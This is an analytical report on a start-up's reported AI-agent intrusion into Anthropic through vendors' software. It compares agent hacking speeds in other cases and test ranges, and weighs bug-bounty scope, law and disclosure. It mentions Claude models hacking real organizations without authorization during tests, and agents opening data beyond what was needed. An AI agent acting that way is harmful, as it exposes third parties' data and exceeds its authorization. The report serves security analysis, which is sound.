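Cathedral's agent logs would be the most useful evidence. Such logs normally record when each run began, which model it used, what commands the agents gave and what people typed to them during the run. A complete set would include the failed runs, so it would show whether 12 hours was typical or the best of several attempts. It would also show how much of the work people did.

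Anthropic's access logs should contain the first probe of its own software and the last failed attempt. They would not show when Cathedral launched its agents, because an agent can spend hours reading public documentation before sending any request that Anthropic could see. The vendors' own logs would be the best evidence for the turn to vendors' software, and they could disprove Cathedral's figure if they showed the same run working for more than 12 hours before it found a path.

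The bug bounty submission also has a timestamp. HackerOne, which hosts the bounty, holds that record, so neither company could easily alter it. The timestamp establishes only the end of the timeline, when Cathedral sent its report. The text of the submission could reveal more, because Cathedral wrote it for engineers who had to reproduce the flaws. It may describe the failed attempts, for which the retellings cite only Anthropic.

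Neither company has made any of these records public, and Cathedral has not published its draft report. Security is a good reason to withhold the technical details and the vendors' names, but a weak reason to withhold the times. Both companies could support their figures without helping an attacker. Anthropic could support "several days" by giving the dates of the first probe and the first data read. Cathedral could support "under 12 hours" by giving the start and end times of the successful run and listing any other runs it tried.

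## What other intrusions and tests show about speed

Other break-ins and tests help show whether AI agents could plausibly find a path into a company in less than 12 hours, as Cathedral claims, and whether that would be unusual. Break-ins at real companies show what works against systems in daily use, but almost nobody publishes failed attempts, and the people who publish successful ones often sell security services. Controlled tests also record failures, but most have no security team fighting back, so agents may look faster than they would be against an alert company.

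### The ethical hack of OpenAI

In September 2026, researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini revealed that they had broken into OpenAI in July with help from Anthropic's Claude. The three work at Hacktron AI, which CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes as a small firm in India. They write in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) that on 25 July they combined two critical flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them access to the company's internal code. To prove they had this access without learning anything sensitive, they used an employee's account with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to submit a proposed change to the code.

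The researchers' route began in another company's software, as Cathedral's did. OpenAI's public forum runs on Discourse, and one of the flaws was in how the forum handled uploaded images. The other was in OpenAI's own log-in system and let the researchers get from the forum to employees' accounts. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, adds that a fix for the image flaw already existed but had not reached the forum's version of Discourse. Discourse later confirmed the flaw and scored its severity at 8.8 out of 10.

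The researchers said the work took "less than 72 hours", according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. That is consistent with Trent's statement that they started looking at the forum's image uploads on 23 July. But the 72 hours would not include any time they may have spent earlier on other parts of OpenAI's systems, just as Cathedral's 12 hours may not include the days its researchers spent on Anthropic's own software.

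The 72-hour figure also differs from Cathedral's because it measures how long three skilled people needed with an AI assistant. According to Trent, the people chose the target and found the weak points, while Claude helped write the code that exploited the image flaw. Agents that search on their own, day and night, could be faster or slower.

*Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problems and paid Hacktron $6,500 through its bug bounty. Companies don't normally pay for flaws they don't think are real, so the break-in is well supported, but the time it took is known only from the researchers' account. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security firm Gray Swan, said that anyone could do this with tools that cost $200 a month. That probably understates the skill involved, but it suggests that a break-in of this kind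 requires far less than Cathedral's $160 million.

### Two hours at McKinsey

The fastest published case also depends most on a seller's account. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, aimed its AI agent at Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with a web address and had no passwords, inside knowledge or person steering it. By CodeWall's timing, it could read and change the platform's entire database within two hours. The company's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the model usage cost $20.

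The flaw was ordinary. McKinsey had left the platform's technical documentation open to the public, and it described more than 200 points where other programs could connect. Twenty-two of them did not require a log-in, and one of those had a database flaw of a kind known for decades. CodeWall says that McKinsey's own scanners had missed it for more than two years. An agent that tests every connection point can quickly find an unprotected one, and in this case it did not have to get past a log-in.

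CodeWall's two hours probably do not include choosing the target. Price had earlier asked a model to pick well-known organizations that publish rules for reporting flaws, and it suggested McKinsey. That step was probably quick, but the two hours also cover only one run against one system, and CodeWall does not say how many other organizations its agent had tried without success.

McKinsey told The Stack that it had confirmed the flaw and fixed it within hours, and that an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher, or anyone else without permission, had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement doesn't mention the two-hour figure. Price says McKinsey's staff read and amended CodeWall's post before it appeared, so they had a chance to object to the figure. But McKinsey had an embarrassing flaw to explain, and may not have cared much whether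 finding it took two hours or ten.

The extent of the access is more doubtful than the speed. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files, which is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's statement unless the agent mostly counted records without opening them. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, judges the flaw credible but says the evidence does not fully support the claimed scope. These doubts do little to weaken the two-hour figure, which requires only that the flaw was real and that the agent reached the database.

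### Entry through a vendor, and attacks that failed

Unlike those two cases, the breach of Drift, Salesloft's chat tool for sales teams, involved a vendor's stored keys to its customers' data. In August 2025 intruders used tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which many companies use to keep their sales records. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. The customers whose data was copied included the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, so even companies that sell good defences were not protected from a vendor's mistake.

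The intruders copied the data over about ten days, but they first got into Salesloft's code storage in March, five months earlier. Measured from when they first used the tokens, the break-in at each customer would seem almost instant. Getting the tokens was the slow part, and the intruders had to do it only once for all 700 organizations. Cathedral's agents may have faced a much easier task than breaking into Salesloft, or a similar one that they finished much faster. The public accounts do not describe the vendors' flaws in enough detail to tell which.

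Reports of successful attacks rarely show how often such attacks fail. Yildirim, citing Reuters, describes an exception in which a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents powered by DeepSeek's models and Claude Code to target more than 1,200 business websites. The agents broke into more than 100 of them over several weeks, or roughly one in 12. Most of these sites were presumably less well defended than Anthropic, and the figures don't show how long each break-in took.

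An attacker needs only one connection that works, so even a low success rate can be enough against a company that uses many vendors. If an attacker had a one-in-12 chance against each product, and each attempt was independent of the others, trying 12 products would give the attacker about a two-in-three chance of getting into at least one. The real chance against a sales or hiring tool could be much higher or lower than one in 12. Still, this makes it less surprising that Cathedral's researchers failed for days against Anthropic's own software and then got in through a vendor's.

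### AI agents and professionals on a university network

The best comparison with human testers is the Stanford-led study *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in the computer science networks of a large research university. About 8,000 machines were in scope, and people were using them for their normal work during the test. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and four days of access in which to do about 10 hours of active work.

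All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access. A competent person can therefore find a serious weakness in a large network in about 10 hours, even without AI. The professionals started with an account, however, which an outsider would first have to obtain.

The team also built its own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which one AI model directs a changing group of others. It ran two versions for 16 hours each but counted only the first 10 hours. The better version submitted 11 flaws, nine of them genuine, and came second overall in a ranking by difficulty and severity, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The other version also submitted 11, but only about half were genuine, and it ranked ahead of five professionals.

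The software around a model made a large difference to the results. The weaker version of ARTEMIS ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the same model came last among the scored entrants when it ran in an older agent system called CyAgent. Claude Code and another agent refused the task, and a third stalled while mapping the network and found nothing. OpenAI's Codex stopped in under 20 minutes. So Cathedral's speed would depend partly on the quality of its own agent software.

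The version of ARTEMIS that placed second cost $59 an hour, or $944 for its full run, about the same hourly rate as the $60 for a professional. Lin and colleagues highlight a cost of $18 an hour, but that was for a weaker version. ARTEMIS's main advantage over a person was that it could follow several leads at once. It started a new agent as soon as a scan turned up something interesting, while one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

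ARTEMIS also missed flaws that people found. When the team gave it hints about four of them, it found each one at least once, with a two-hour limit for each level of hint. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble spotting where a flaw might be than exploiting it. Cathedral's staff may have removed the slowest part of the search if they pointed the agents at vendors' tools that already looked weak.

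The experiment's rules put outside vendors and cloud providers off limits, whereas Cathedral got in through a vendor. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Ten people are too few for firm statistics. Four of the researchers, including Fredrikson, are affiliated with Gray Swan, so this study also has commercial interests behind it, although the team released the code for ARTEMIS so that others can repeat the work. The models were more than a year old by the time of Cathedral's intrusion, and newer ones are much more capable.

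### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this improvement on simulated company networks known as cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version also solved another range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

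AISI had deliberately built an attack route into "The Last Ones". Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI planted none in Zero Energy, a harder range that it spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the models started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no account on it. They had to gain administrator control of the research section and received no further guidance. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

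| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success | No success |

The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This shows that an agent working alone can take over a fairly well-defended network in less than 12 hours, though the typical run took longer. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, after Cathedral had reported its findings to Anthropic. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time on Zero Energy, even though it nearly completes "The Last Ones". Depending on the model, then, an attack can take hours or fail altogether, and Cathedral has not said which models it used.

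Some features of Zero Energy made the models' task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally limit the models' use for hacking. The network ran automatic protection software, but no security team responded to alerts. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. A set-up mistake let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so some of the measured times may be too short.

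Other features could have made the test harder. Zero Energy had no real users and none of the neglected old systems found in a real company, either of which can give an intruder a way in. Nobody steered the models, and AISI notes that human help or a bigger budget could improve their results. The range also had no cloud log-in services, which most organizations use. Its times are therefore weak evidence of how long an attack on a vendor's online software would take, since that software could be easier or harder to enter than a hardened office network.

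AISI has also tried models on a test copy of its own platform. Starting with an ordinary user's access, one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in usage costs. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This example is more trustworthy than most published break-ins because AISI was reporting a flaw in its own platform and had no product to sell. The whole project cost up to £1,000 because it included runs with several models, so quoting only the successful run would make the search look several times cheaper than it was.

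### Whether under 12 hours is plausible

The most common objection to such tests is that they lack a security team, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders. The objection matters less for an attack through a vendor than for a direct one. Anthropic's security team could see only part of what happened inside a vendor's product, so it may have done little to resist Cathedral's agents there. A vendor with a good security team could still have slowed or stopped them.

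A skilled, well-funded team with AI agents could quite plausibly have found a path through vendors' software in less than 12 hours in the autumn of 2026. CodeWall reports a much shorter time against a badly protected system, and all ten professionals who tested a university network found a critical flaw in about 10 hours of work. Zero Energy shows that a model released only weeks later can compromise even a hardened network in under six hours. None of this is evidence that Cathedral's agents did it, but the claim requires only abilities that others have already demonstrated.

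It is harder to judge how unusual 12 hours would be. That is not exceptional for a single successful run, but it is probably too short as an estimate of how long it takes to break into a chosen company, starting from nothing and counting every failure. Hacktron's researchers needed up to three days, the intruders at Salesloft took months, and the agents that attacked more than 1,200 websites failed against most of them.

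## Whether the intrusion kept to the bug bounty's rules

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the rules in two ways. The company told the Post that Cathedral had not disclosed everything it did, and Logan Graham said on X that the approach was "unusual and out of scope" because, in Wright's paraphrase, it relied on several flaws in other companies' software. In its defence, Cathedral says in its draft report that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. That doesn't address either accusation, since a researcher who reads very little data can still enter a system that is out of scope or leave something out of the report.

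### Which rules applied

Two policies probably applied in October. The policy on Anthropic's HackerOne page, dated 7 May 2026, governs the bug bounty. The older *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers anyone who finds a flaw in the company's systems. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* still listed the older policy in late July 2026. The contact file Anthropic publishes for researchers, valid until the end of the year, directs reports to HackerOne but links to the older policy as the one to follow.

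Anthropic can amend either text at any time, so the October wording may have differed from what follows. A large change seems unlikely, because the two documents were written more than a year apart and have almost the same rules on data, proof and safe harbour.

Cathedral reported its findings through the bounty, but anyone can submit a report to HackerOne after breaking the bounty's rules, so the report doesn't show that the work was permitted. Chowdhary doesn't separate reporting from permission when he writes that the test took place under an "authorized vulnerability disclosure program".

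### Scope and vendors' systems

The older policy excludes any system that a third party owns, operates or controls, including a service provider's, "even where under an Anthropic domain". Under it, researchers who want to test such a system should follow the third party's own disclosure rules. The bounty policy lacks this explicit exclusion, but it covers only people testing "Anthropic's systems" and relies on a separate list of assets. That list could have included a rented tool, though Graham's remark implies that it didn't.

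Cathedral has some grounds for arguing that it kept to the rules. The bounty lets researchers combine several flaws in one report to show their impact, so using a chain did not in itself break the rules. Anthropic also offers $100, at its discretion, for flaws that third parties fix in coordination with it, so it must have expected some reports about outside code. And according to press accounts, Anthropic describes the systems the researchers entered as its own sales, human resources and IT systems, so Cathedral could argue that they were in scope.

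These arguments are weak. An offer to pay for reports of flaws in outside code is not permission to attack a vendor's servers, because researchers can find such flaws in code that Anthropic runs on its own servers. How the researchers got in also matters, as well as what they reached. Both companies say the researchers got in through third-party software, and the vendors had to fix it, so at least some of the flaws were in the vendors' code and not just in Anthropic's settings. Unless Anthropic was running that software on its own machines, the approach was out of scope.

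### Reading and keeping data

Anthropic's rules on data are stricter than the standard Cathedral claims to have met. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as is "minimally required" to prove that it exists, and they must avoid opening the data it exposes. Opening a record or two is common practice, but Anthropic's rules prohibit deliberately reading even one message, on Slack or elsewhere.

According to the draft report, the Slack messages that Cathedral reached discussed advanced models, so a person or an agent must have seen at least part of them, perhaps only channel names or previews. Agents looking for sensitive information don't find it by accident, so Cathedral probably broke the rule on inadvertent access. Cathedral could reply that an agent opened files its operators never meant it to. Anthropic wrote its rules with human researchers in mind, and they don't make clear whether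 such access would count as inadvertent.

Researchers also may not download or keep any data. It is not known whether Cathedral did. The rule is awkward to follow because the older policy also asks researchers to be ready to supply screenshots or screen recordings as proof, and a screenshot of an exposed salary record is a copy of that record.

### What Cathedral had to report

The outlets describe the non-disclosure accusation differently. Yildirim writes that Cathedral failed to disclose the full extent of its activity, and Chowdhary writes that it did not disclose all of its testing. 凤凰网's wording is narrower and refers to activity inside Anthropic's systems.

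Neither policy requires researchers to list everything they did, but researchers must report any data they open inadvertently. The only stated penalty for breaking the bounty's rule on reproducible detail is the loss of the reward. Cathedral would therefore have broken an explicit rule if it left out records that its agents had opened, but not if it left out only its days of failed attempts.

Anthropic has not said publicly what was missing. Agents can take thousands of actions in a few hours, and Cathedral's staff may have summarized them carelessly without meaning to hide anything. The accusation is plausible but will remain unproven until Anthropic publishes the comparison it must have made between the bounty submission and its own logs.

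The table applies the main rules to the known facts.

| Rule | Known facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test only Anthropic's systems | Both companies say that entry was through third-party software | Broken, unless Anthropic ran the software itself |
| Open no data or messages except by accident | Cathedral describes what the Slack messages discussed | Probably broken |
| Go no further than needed to prove the flaw | Cathedral claims the "absolute minimum", but no logs are public | Undeterminable |
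| Download and keep nothing | Neither company has commented publicly | Undeterminable |
| Report any data opened by accident | Anthropic says the disclosure was incomplete, without details | Undeterminable |
| Mark web traffic with a HackerOne username | Neither company has commented publicly | Undeterminable |
| Test for the sole purpose of finding flaws and reporting them to Anthropic | People with knowledge of the project say it was meant to draw attention to AI developers' security | Undeterminable |
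| Tell no third party before Anthropic's written confirmation | Officials and the Post had the draft within weeks, but Anthropic may have agreed | Undeterminable |
| Make no threats and demand no payment | Anthropic is not known to have alleged either | Met, as far as is known |
| Destroy no data and disrupt no service | Anthropic is not known to have alleged either | Met, as far as is known |

### Why safe harbour stops at the vendor

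Both policies include a safe harbour for researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Anthropic reserves that judgement for itself ("in our sole determination"), so the company accusing Cathedral also decides whether the safe harbour protects Cathedral. Because the policies require only a good-faith effort, Anthropic could find that Cathedral went out of scope and still treat it as protected.

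The vendors made no such promise, and Anthropic could not make it for them. A company that adopts HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text, likewise acknowledges that it cannot authorize research on third-party infrastructure and that its promise does not bind third parties. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), HackerOne's newer safe harbour for AI research also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

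GitHub, the code-hosting company, also refuses to authorize out-of-scope testing on behalf of third parties. But before it shares even anonymous details of a report with an affected vendor, it gets the vendor's written commitment not to sue the researcher or contact the police over the report. Anthropic's bounty policy has no comparable step, and researchers who submit a report let Anthropic share the details with third parties as needed.

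The Gold Standard text also protects researchers more than Anthropic's own text does. A company that adopts it promises not to report good-faith researchers, and to make their good faith known if someone else takes legal action against them. HackerOne lists Anthropic's old reporting channel, which closed in May, as covered by the Gold Standard, but the same field is blank for the bounty. If the Gold Standard did not cover the bounty, Cathedral had only Anthropic's narrower promise, which did not stop Anthropic from telling federal officials about the intrusion.

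A lack of authorization can also affect the company intruded on. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that authorizing research in advance may help distinguish it from a data breach under some privacy laws. If nobody authorized the access, Anthropic and the vendors may have had to consider whether to notify the people whose records Cathedral's agents opened. The press accounts mention no such notices.

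### Computer crime law and good-faith research

The main relevant US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which sets criminal and civil penalties for some kinds of hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, as the law firm Kaufman & Canoles notes in *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*.

In 2022 the Department of Justice first directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use what they learn primarily to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. The policy requires prosecutors to consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the Act. The department has since moved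 the announcement to an archive of material that may be outdated, so the policy may have changed by October 2026.

Breaking a bounty's rules or breaching terms of service is not enough for a federal charge under this policy. The department concentrates on people who had no permission to use a computer at all, or who knowingly went beyond the part they could use. Its example of the second group is someone with one email account who reads other users' emails. If Cathedral opened an ordinary customer account with a vendor and used it to reach Anthropic's data, it did something very similar. If it had no account, it would fall into the first group.

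Its defence would then rest on good faith, for which it has a fairly strong case. Cathedral told both Anthropic and the vendors, and no outlet reports that it asked for money. A prosecutor could point to the word "solely" in the policy, since the intrusion also advertised Cathedral's product. But most security researchers hope to gain money or reputation from their work, and if that alone counted as bad faith, the policy would protect almost nobody. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) says that the evidence must show good-faith research in both the person's actions and their intent. Missing records of what the agents opened could therefore also weaken this defence.

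The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors and does not change the law. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, it does not affect civil claims, so a vendor could still sue Cathedral even if the government thought Cathedral had acted well. Anthropic could also sue if it decided that its safe harbour did not apply.

The use of agents adds further uncertainty because Anthropic itself has described liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. That question probably matters less for Cathedral than for a company whose agents attack somebody unprompted, because Cathedral's people chose the target and sent the agents to attack it. It could still matter for individual steps, such as opening a file that the instructions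 had put off limits.

News coverage mentions no lawsuit, criminal charge or ban from the bounty, and no reward. If Anthropic paid under its rule for flaws that third parties fix, Cathedral would have received $100 per flaw.

### How the draft report got out

Cathedral says it reported its findings in October, and the Post published on October 26, so at most 25 days passed in between. By then officials were circulating the draft inside the government, and the Post had shown it to Alex Stamos for review.

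Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to a third party until it confirms in writing that they may. It makes an exception for similar flaws in other organizations' services, so Cathedral was free to warn the vendors. The rules make no exception for telling journalists or government officials.

HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, in a version dated 27 July 2026, set out when a report may become public. Once the company has closed the report, either side can ask to publish it, and what happens next depends on the setting that the company has chosen:

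- By default, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if neither side objects.
- Under "mutual agreement", the company must formally approve. If it ignores the request for 180 days despite regular reminders, the researcher may publish as a last resort, unless the company's policy forbids it.
- Under "disabled", the report stays private unless the company decides otherwise.

Publication after 25 days or less is therefore fast but not necessarily a breach of the rules, since the two sides can agree on an early date. Other researchers in 2026 were more visibly careful. Hacktron's team broke into OpenAI in July and published in September, and CodeWall let McKinsey's staff amend its post before publishing it. Alt Security publicly identified five flaws, all of which now have fixes. It reported dozens of others privately, and many of those still had no fix when Matthews wrote about them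 in November.

It isn't known who gave the draft to the Post. Someone at Cathedral, which wrote it, most likely shared it first, but an official could have passed it on. If Cathedral gave it to officials without Anthropic's written confirmation, it broke the rule before any journalist was involved. Cathedral may have felt it owed the government a warning, since it was already working for federal agencies. Anthropic also chose to tell federal officials about the intrusion, but that did not release Cathedral from the rule.

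None of Anthropic's reported complaints is about publicity. That is slight evidence that it had agreed to some disclosure, though it may have preferred to argue about other things. The leak probably did little to help attackers, because Cathedral did not name the vendors and, by Anthropic's account, the vendors had already fixed the flaws. It hurt Anthropic mostly by taking away its control over the timing of the disclosure, shortly before its stock-market debut.

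### The case for each company

Cathedral's best argument is that real attackers ignore a bug bounty's scope. Its researchers tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. If they had stopped there, as the rules required, Anthropic would have had good reason to feel safe while its salary records and internal messages were exposed through flaws in vendors' products. A foreign intelligence service that found the same flaws would not have told anyone. The vendors fixed their products because of the intrusion, which probably protected their other customers too.

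This is a strong argument for testing vendors, but a weaker one for testing them without permission. Cathedral could have asked Anthropic and the vendors to agree to a joint test. It could also have opened its own account with each vendor that allowed testing and tried to break into that account, putting only its own data at risk. Either would probably have been slower, and a vendor might have refused. Testing Cathedral's own accounts would also not have shown how Anthropic had connected the tools to its data, which may have been a large part of the problem.

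Anthropic's best argument is that its employees did not agree to let a start-up look at their pay, and its customers and partners did not agree to have their contact details exposed. The vendors' other customers had no say either, and they may have had data on the same servers, where a careless command from an agent could have damaged or revealed it. If one customer's bounty could justify attacking a vendor, researchers could attack a vendor with 700 customers in the name of any of them. The vendor's security team would also find it harder to tell researchers from criminals, who could claim to be doing research once caught.

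Anthropic sets itself a similar limit in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which covers closed-source software only where the company has authorization to test it. It has not always kept its models within such limits. Chowdhary notes that Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked real organizations in three incidents during its own tests. Those unauthorized intrusions do not make Cathedral's acceptable.

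Anthropic is right that the bounty did not permit this test, and it had good reasons to exclude its vendors. But only honest researchers respect a bounty's scope, so a company that excludes its vendors needs some other way to have them tested. Anthropic could include a right to test in its vendor contracts, or invite researchers to joint exercises that the vendors have approved. It has not said whether it did either before October.

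## Cathedral's reputation before the OpenAI partnership

The public knew Cathedral for its money and its founders' politics until the Post's story, which made it known for a break-in. Anthropic's complaints about Cathedral's conduct did not deter OpenAI, which announced a partnership with the start-up seven days after the story. The evidence that the break-in won Cathedral the partnership is circumstantial.

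### Before 26 October

Nearly everything the public knew about Cathedral before the intrusion came from one Reuters story in July. Edwards (2026) retold it for readers in government contracting in *Cyber Startup Cathedral Raises $160M at $1.4B Valuation*. She listed the founders' official positions and the plan to seek contracts but left out the racist posts linked to Elez. Dunya News (2026), in *Ex-DOGE staff launch AI military cyber startup valued at $1.4 billion*, another version of the Reuters story, calls them "controversial social media posts".

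Constantin was more sceptical. Cathedral had disclosed no revenue or contracts, so Constantin credited its valuation to the founders' relationships in government rather than to anything its product had done. According to Constantin, people who had cut the government's staff were now selling services back to it, and they would need to show "contracts, not connections" by the next funding round. Constantin was guessing at why investors had valued the company so highly. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia had not answered Reuters' questions, and they may have seen private demonstrations before they invested. But nobody outside the company could point to a flaw Cathedral had found or a system it had protected.

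Cathedral had presumably published nothing by July, since Wright found only a bare website and an X profile without posts on 3 November, after the intrusion. Cathedral is also missing from the signatories of OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that more than 100 organizations had signed by late August, including Anthropic, HackerOne and several security start-ups. Its absence means little, since a company avoiding publicity had no reason to sign.

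### The federal contracts

Cathedral had a better reputation inside the government, though the only known source for its contracts there is the anonymous official who spoke to the Post. 凤凰网 writes that three agencies had recently signed contracts, while Tangermann writes of "at least three". The retellings do not name the agencies or give dates or sums, so the contracts could range from a few weeks of advice to a large programme.

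The official described the contracts in the Post's article, so the agencies had signed before it was published, and the publicity cannot have led to the contracts. It is less clear whether the agencies also signed before the intrusion. In July Cathedral was still planning to seek government work, which suggests that they signed between late July and late October. The intrusion may have happened at any time in the same period.

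Most of the contracts were probably signed or well advanced before any official read about Anthropic's systems. An agency could have read Cathedral's draft report and signed a contract because of it before 26 October, but Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in October, so the agency would have had less than four weeks. Federal agencies rarely go from a first meeting to a signed contract that fast, and three of them would have had to do it.

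Cathedral had thus partly met Constantin's test before the public heard of the intrusion. However, it is unclear whether Cathedral won the contracts on ability or through its founders' connections.

### After 26 October

The Post's article gave reporters more than funding to cover, but they still emphasized the founders' past. Yildirim put "Former DOGE Staffers" in her headline on the first day and called Elez's posts "ridiculously racist". Two days later, Tangermann called the start-up "Elon Musk-Linked" in a headline, although the only reported link is that the founders used to work for Musk. 凤凰网 placed Cathedral in a wave of companies started by former DOGE staff and described it as selling AI security tools to both the government and businesses, a broader market than the military one Reuters had reported in July.

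By 3 November, Wright was describing Cathedral as "best known" for reportedly hacking into Anthropic. This is one journalist's judgement, but it is hard to dispute because Cathedral had no other public work. Wright also called the company "shadowy" and repeated the story of Elez's posts.

Some coverage of the OpenAI partnership was much more favorable. The summary of Webindia123's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* (2026) describes Cathedral as a "cybersecurity research firm". The summary of Ticong's *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026) refers only to "outside researchers". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) mentions Cathedral's work for OpenAI but does not mention DOGE or Anthropic.

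| Date in 2026 | Source | Introduces Cathedral as | What Cathedral had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Edwards | A start-up founded by former DOGE staffers | Raised $160 million |
| 23 July | Constantin | A "stealth" military cybersecurity start-up | Raised $160 million |
| 26 October | Yildirim | A new start-up founded by members of DOGE | Claimed to have breached Anthropic |
| 3 November | Wright | A "shadowy" start-up founded by former DOGE employees | Reportedly hacked Anthropic and teamed up with OpenAI |
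| 3 November | Webindia123 | A "cybersecurity research firm" | Partnered with OpenAI |
| 8 November | EconoTimes | Cathedral, with no description | Agreed to a security project with OpenAI |

Short news items about corporate announcements tend to repeat the company's wording, and OpenAI had no reason to mention DOGE, so the kinder descriptions of Cathedral don't show that journalists had changed their minds about it. But a reader who first learned of Cathedral from one of these items would have taken it for an ordinary security firm.

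### Skill, candour and politics

Most of the praise for Cathedral was for what it found rather than for its skill. Alex Stamos, the specialist who reviewed the draft report for the Post, judged the problem significant, but a serious flaw can be easy to find. The administration official who spoke of "a bunch of kids" was alarmed at how easy the break-in looked, which is not praise for the team. OpenAI praised the team more directly, for its "differentiated expertise and approaches", but companies usually speak well of new partners. Cathedral's public reputation for skill therefore rests on a single result, though a good one, because Anthropic confirmed it.

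Doubts about Cathedral's candour first arose in October, from Anthropic's accusation that its disclosure was incomplete. Anthropic had an interest in discrediting Cathedral, but the accusation could still do lasting harm to a security company. Clients who let outsiders attack their systems have to trust them to report everything they opened, so a client who believed Anthropic would hesitate to hire Cathedral however good its agents were. Cathedral has not publicly answered the accusation.

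The doubts about politics are older, and the intrusion made them more relevant because of the administration's conflict with Anthropic. They concern the founders' character and motives, so someone can share all of them and still think the team very capable. They also matter less to some customers. A federal agency, for example, may find the ties to the administration reassuring, even if they put off a Gizmodo reader.

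### OpenAI's announcement of 2 November

OpenAI announced the partnership in a post about its next "security sprint", a short period when many people focus on finding and fixing flaws. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's teams and use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. OpenAI will therefore be able to keep its own record of what the models do, and will depend less on Cathedral's account of its work than Anthropic did.

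In a statement for the post, Kliger praised OpenAI for bringing in outside firms and for using its own models to keep testing its defences, and said Cathedral would help find weaknesses and test fixes. "Every company should be thinking about how to put these capabilities to work," he added. Kliger was addressing the same potential customers as the draft report's "wake-up call", in a friendlier tone. The statement is Cathedral's first on-the-record comment in any of the coverage.

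Neither OpenAI's description of the project nor Kliger's statement mentions Anthropic. The closest OpenAI came was a reference to "recent incidents across the industry", which Wright quotes. That could refer to Cathedral's intrusion or to the intrusion at OpenAI by Hacktron's researchers, which became public in September. It could equally refer to the flaws that researchers had just found in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, which led governments to take sites offline in October. OpenAI had good reason to be vague, because Anthropic had said a week earlier that Cathedral's approach was out of scope, and praising it might have encouraged other researchers to attack OpenAI's vendors.

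Wright's headline says OpenAI "hires" Cathedral, but OpenAI wrote only that it was "partnering" with the company, and no outlet reports a fee. OpenAI did not say when the sprint would start or which systems Cathedral could attack. It announced higher bug bounty rewards along with the partnership. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exceptional critical findings can earn up to that amount.

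### Whether the intrusion won Cathedral the partnership

The timing suggests that the intrusion may have led to the partnership, which OpenAI announced exactly a week after the Post published its story. The intrusion also showed a relevant skill, since Cathedral had just got into the systems of OpenAI's closest competitor, which had similar secrets to protect. If OpenAI chose its partner on the public record, the intrusion was the only evidence it had about Cathedral.

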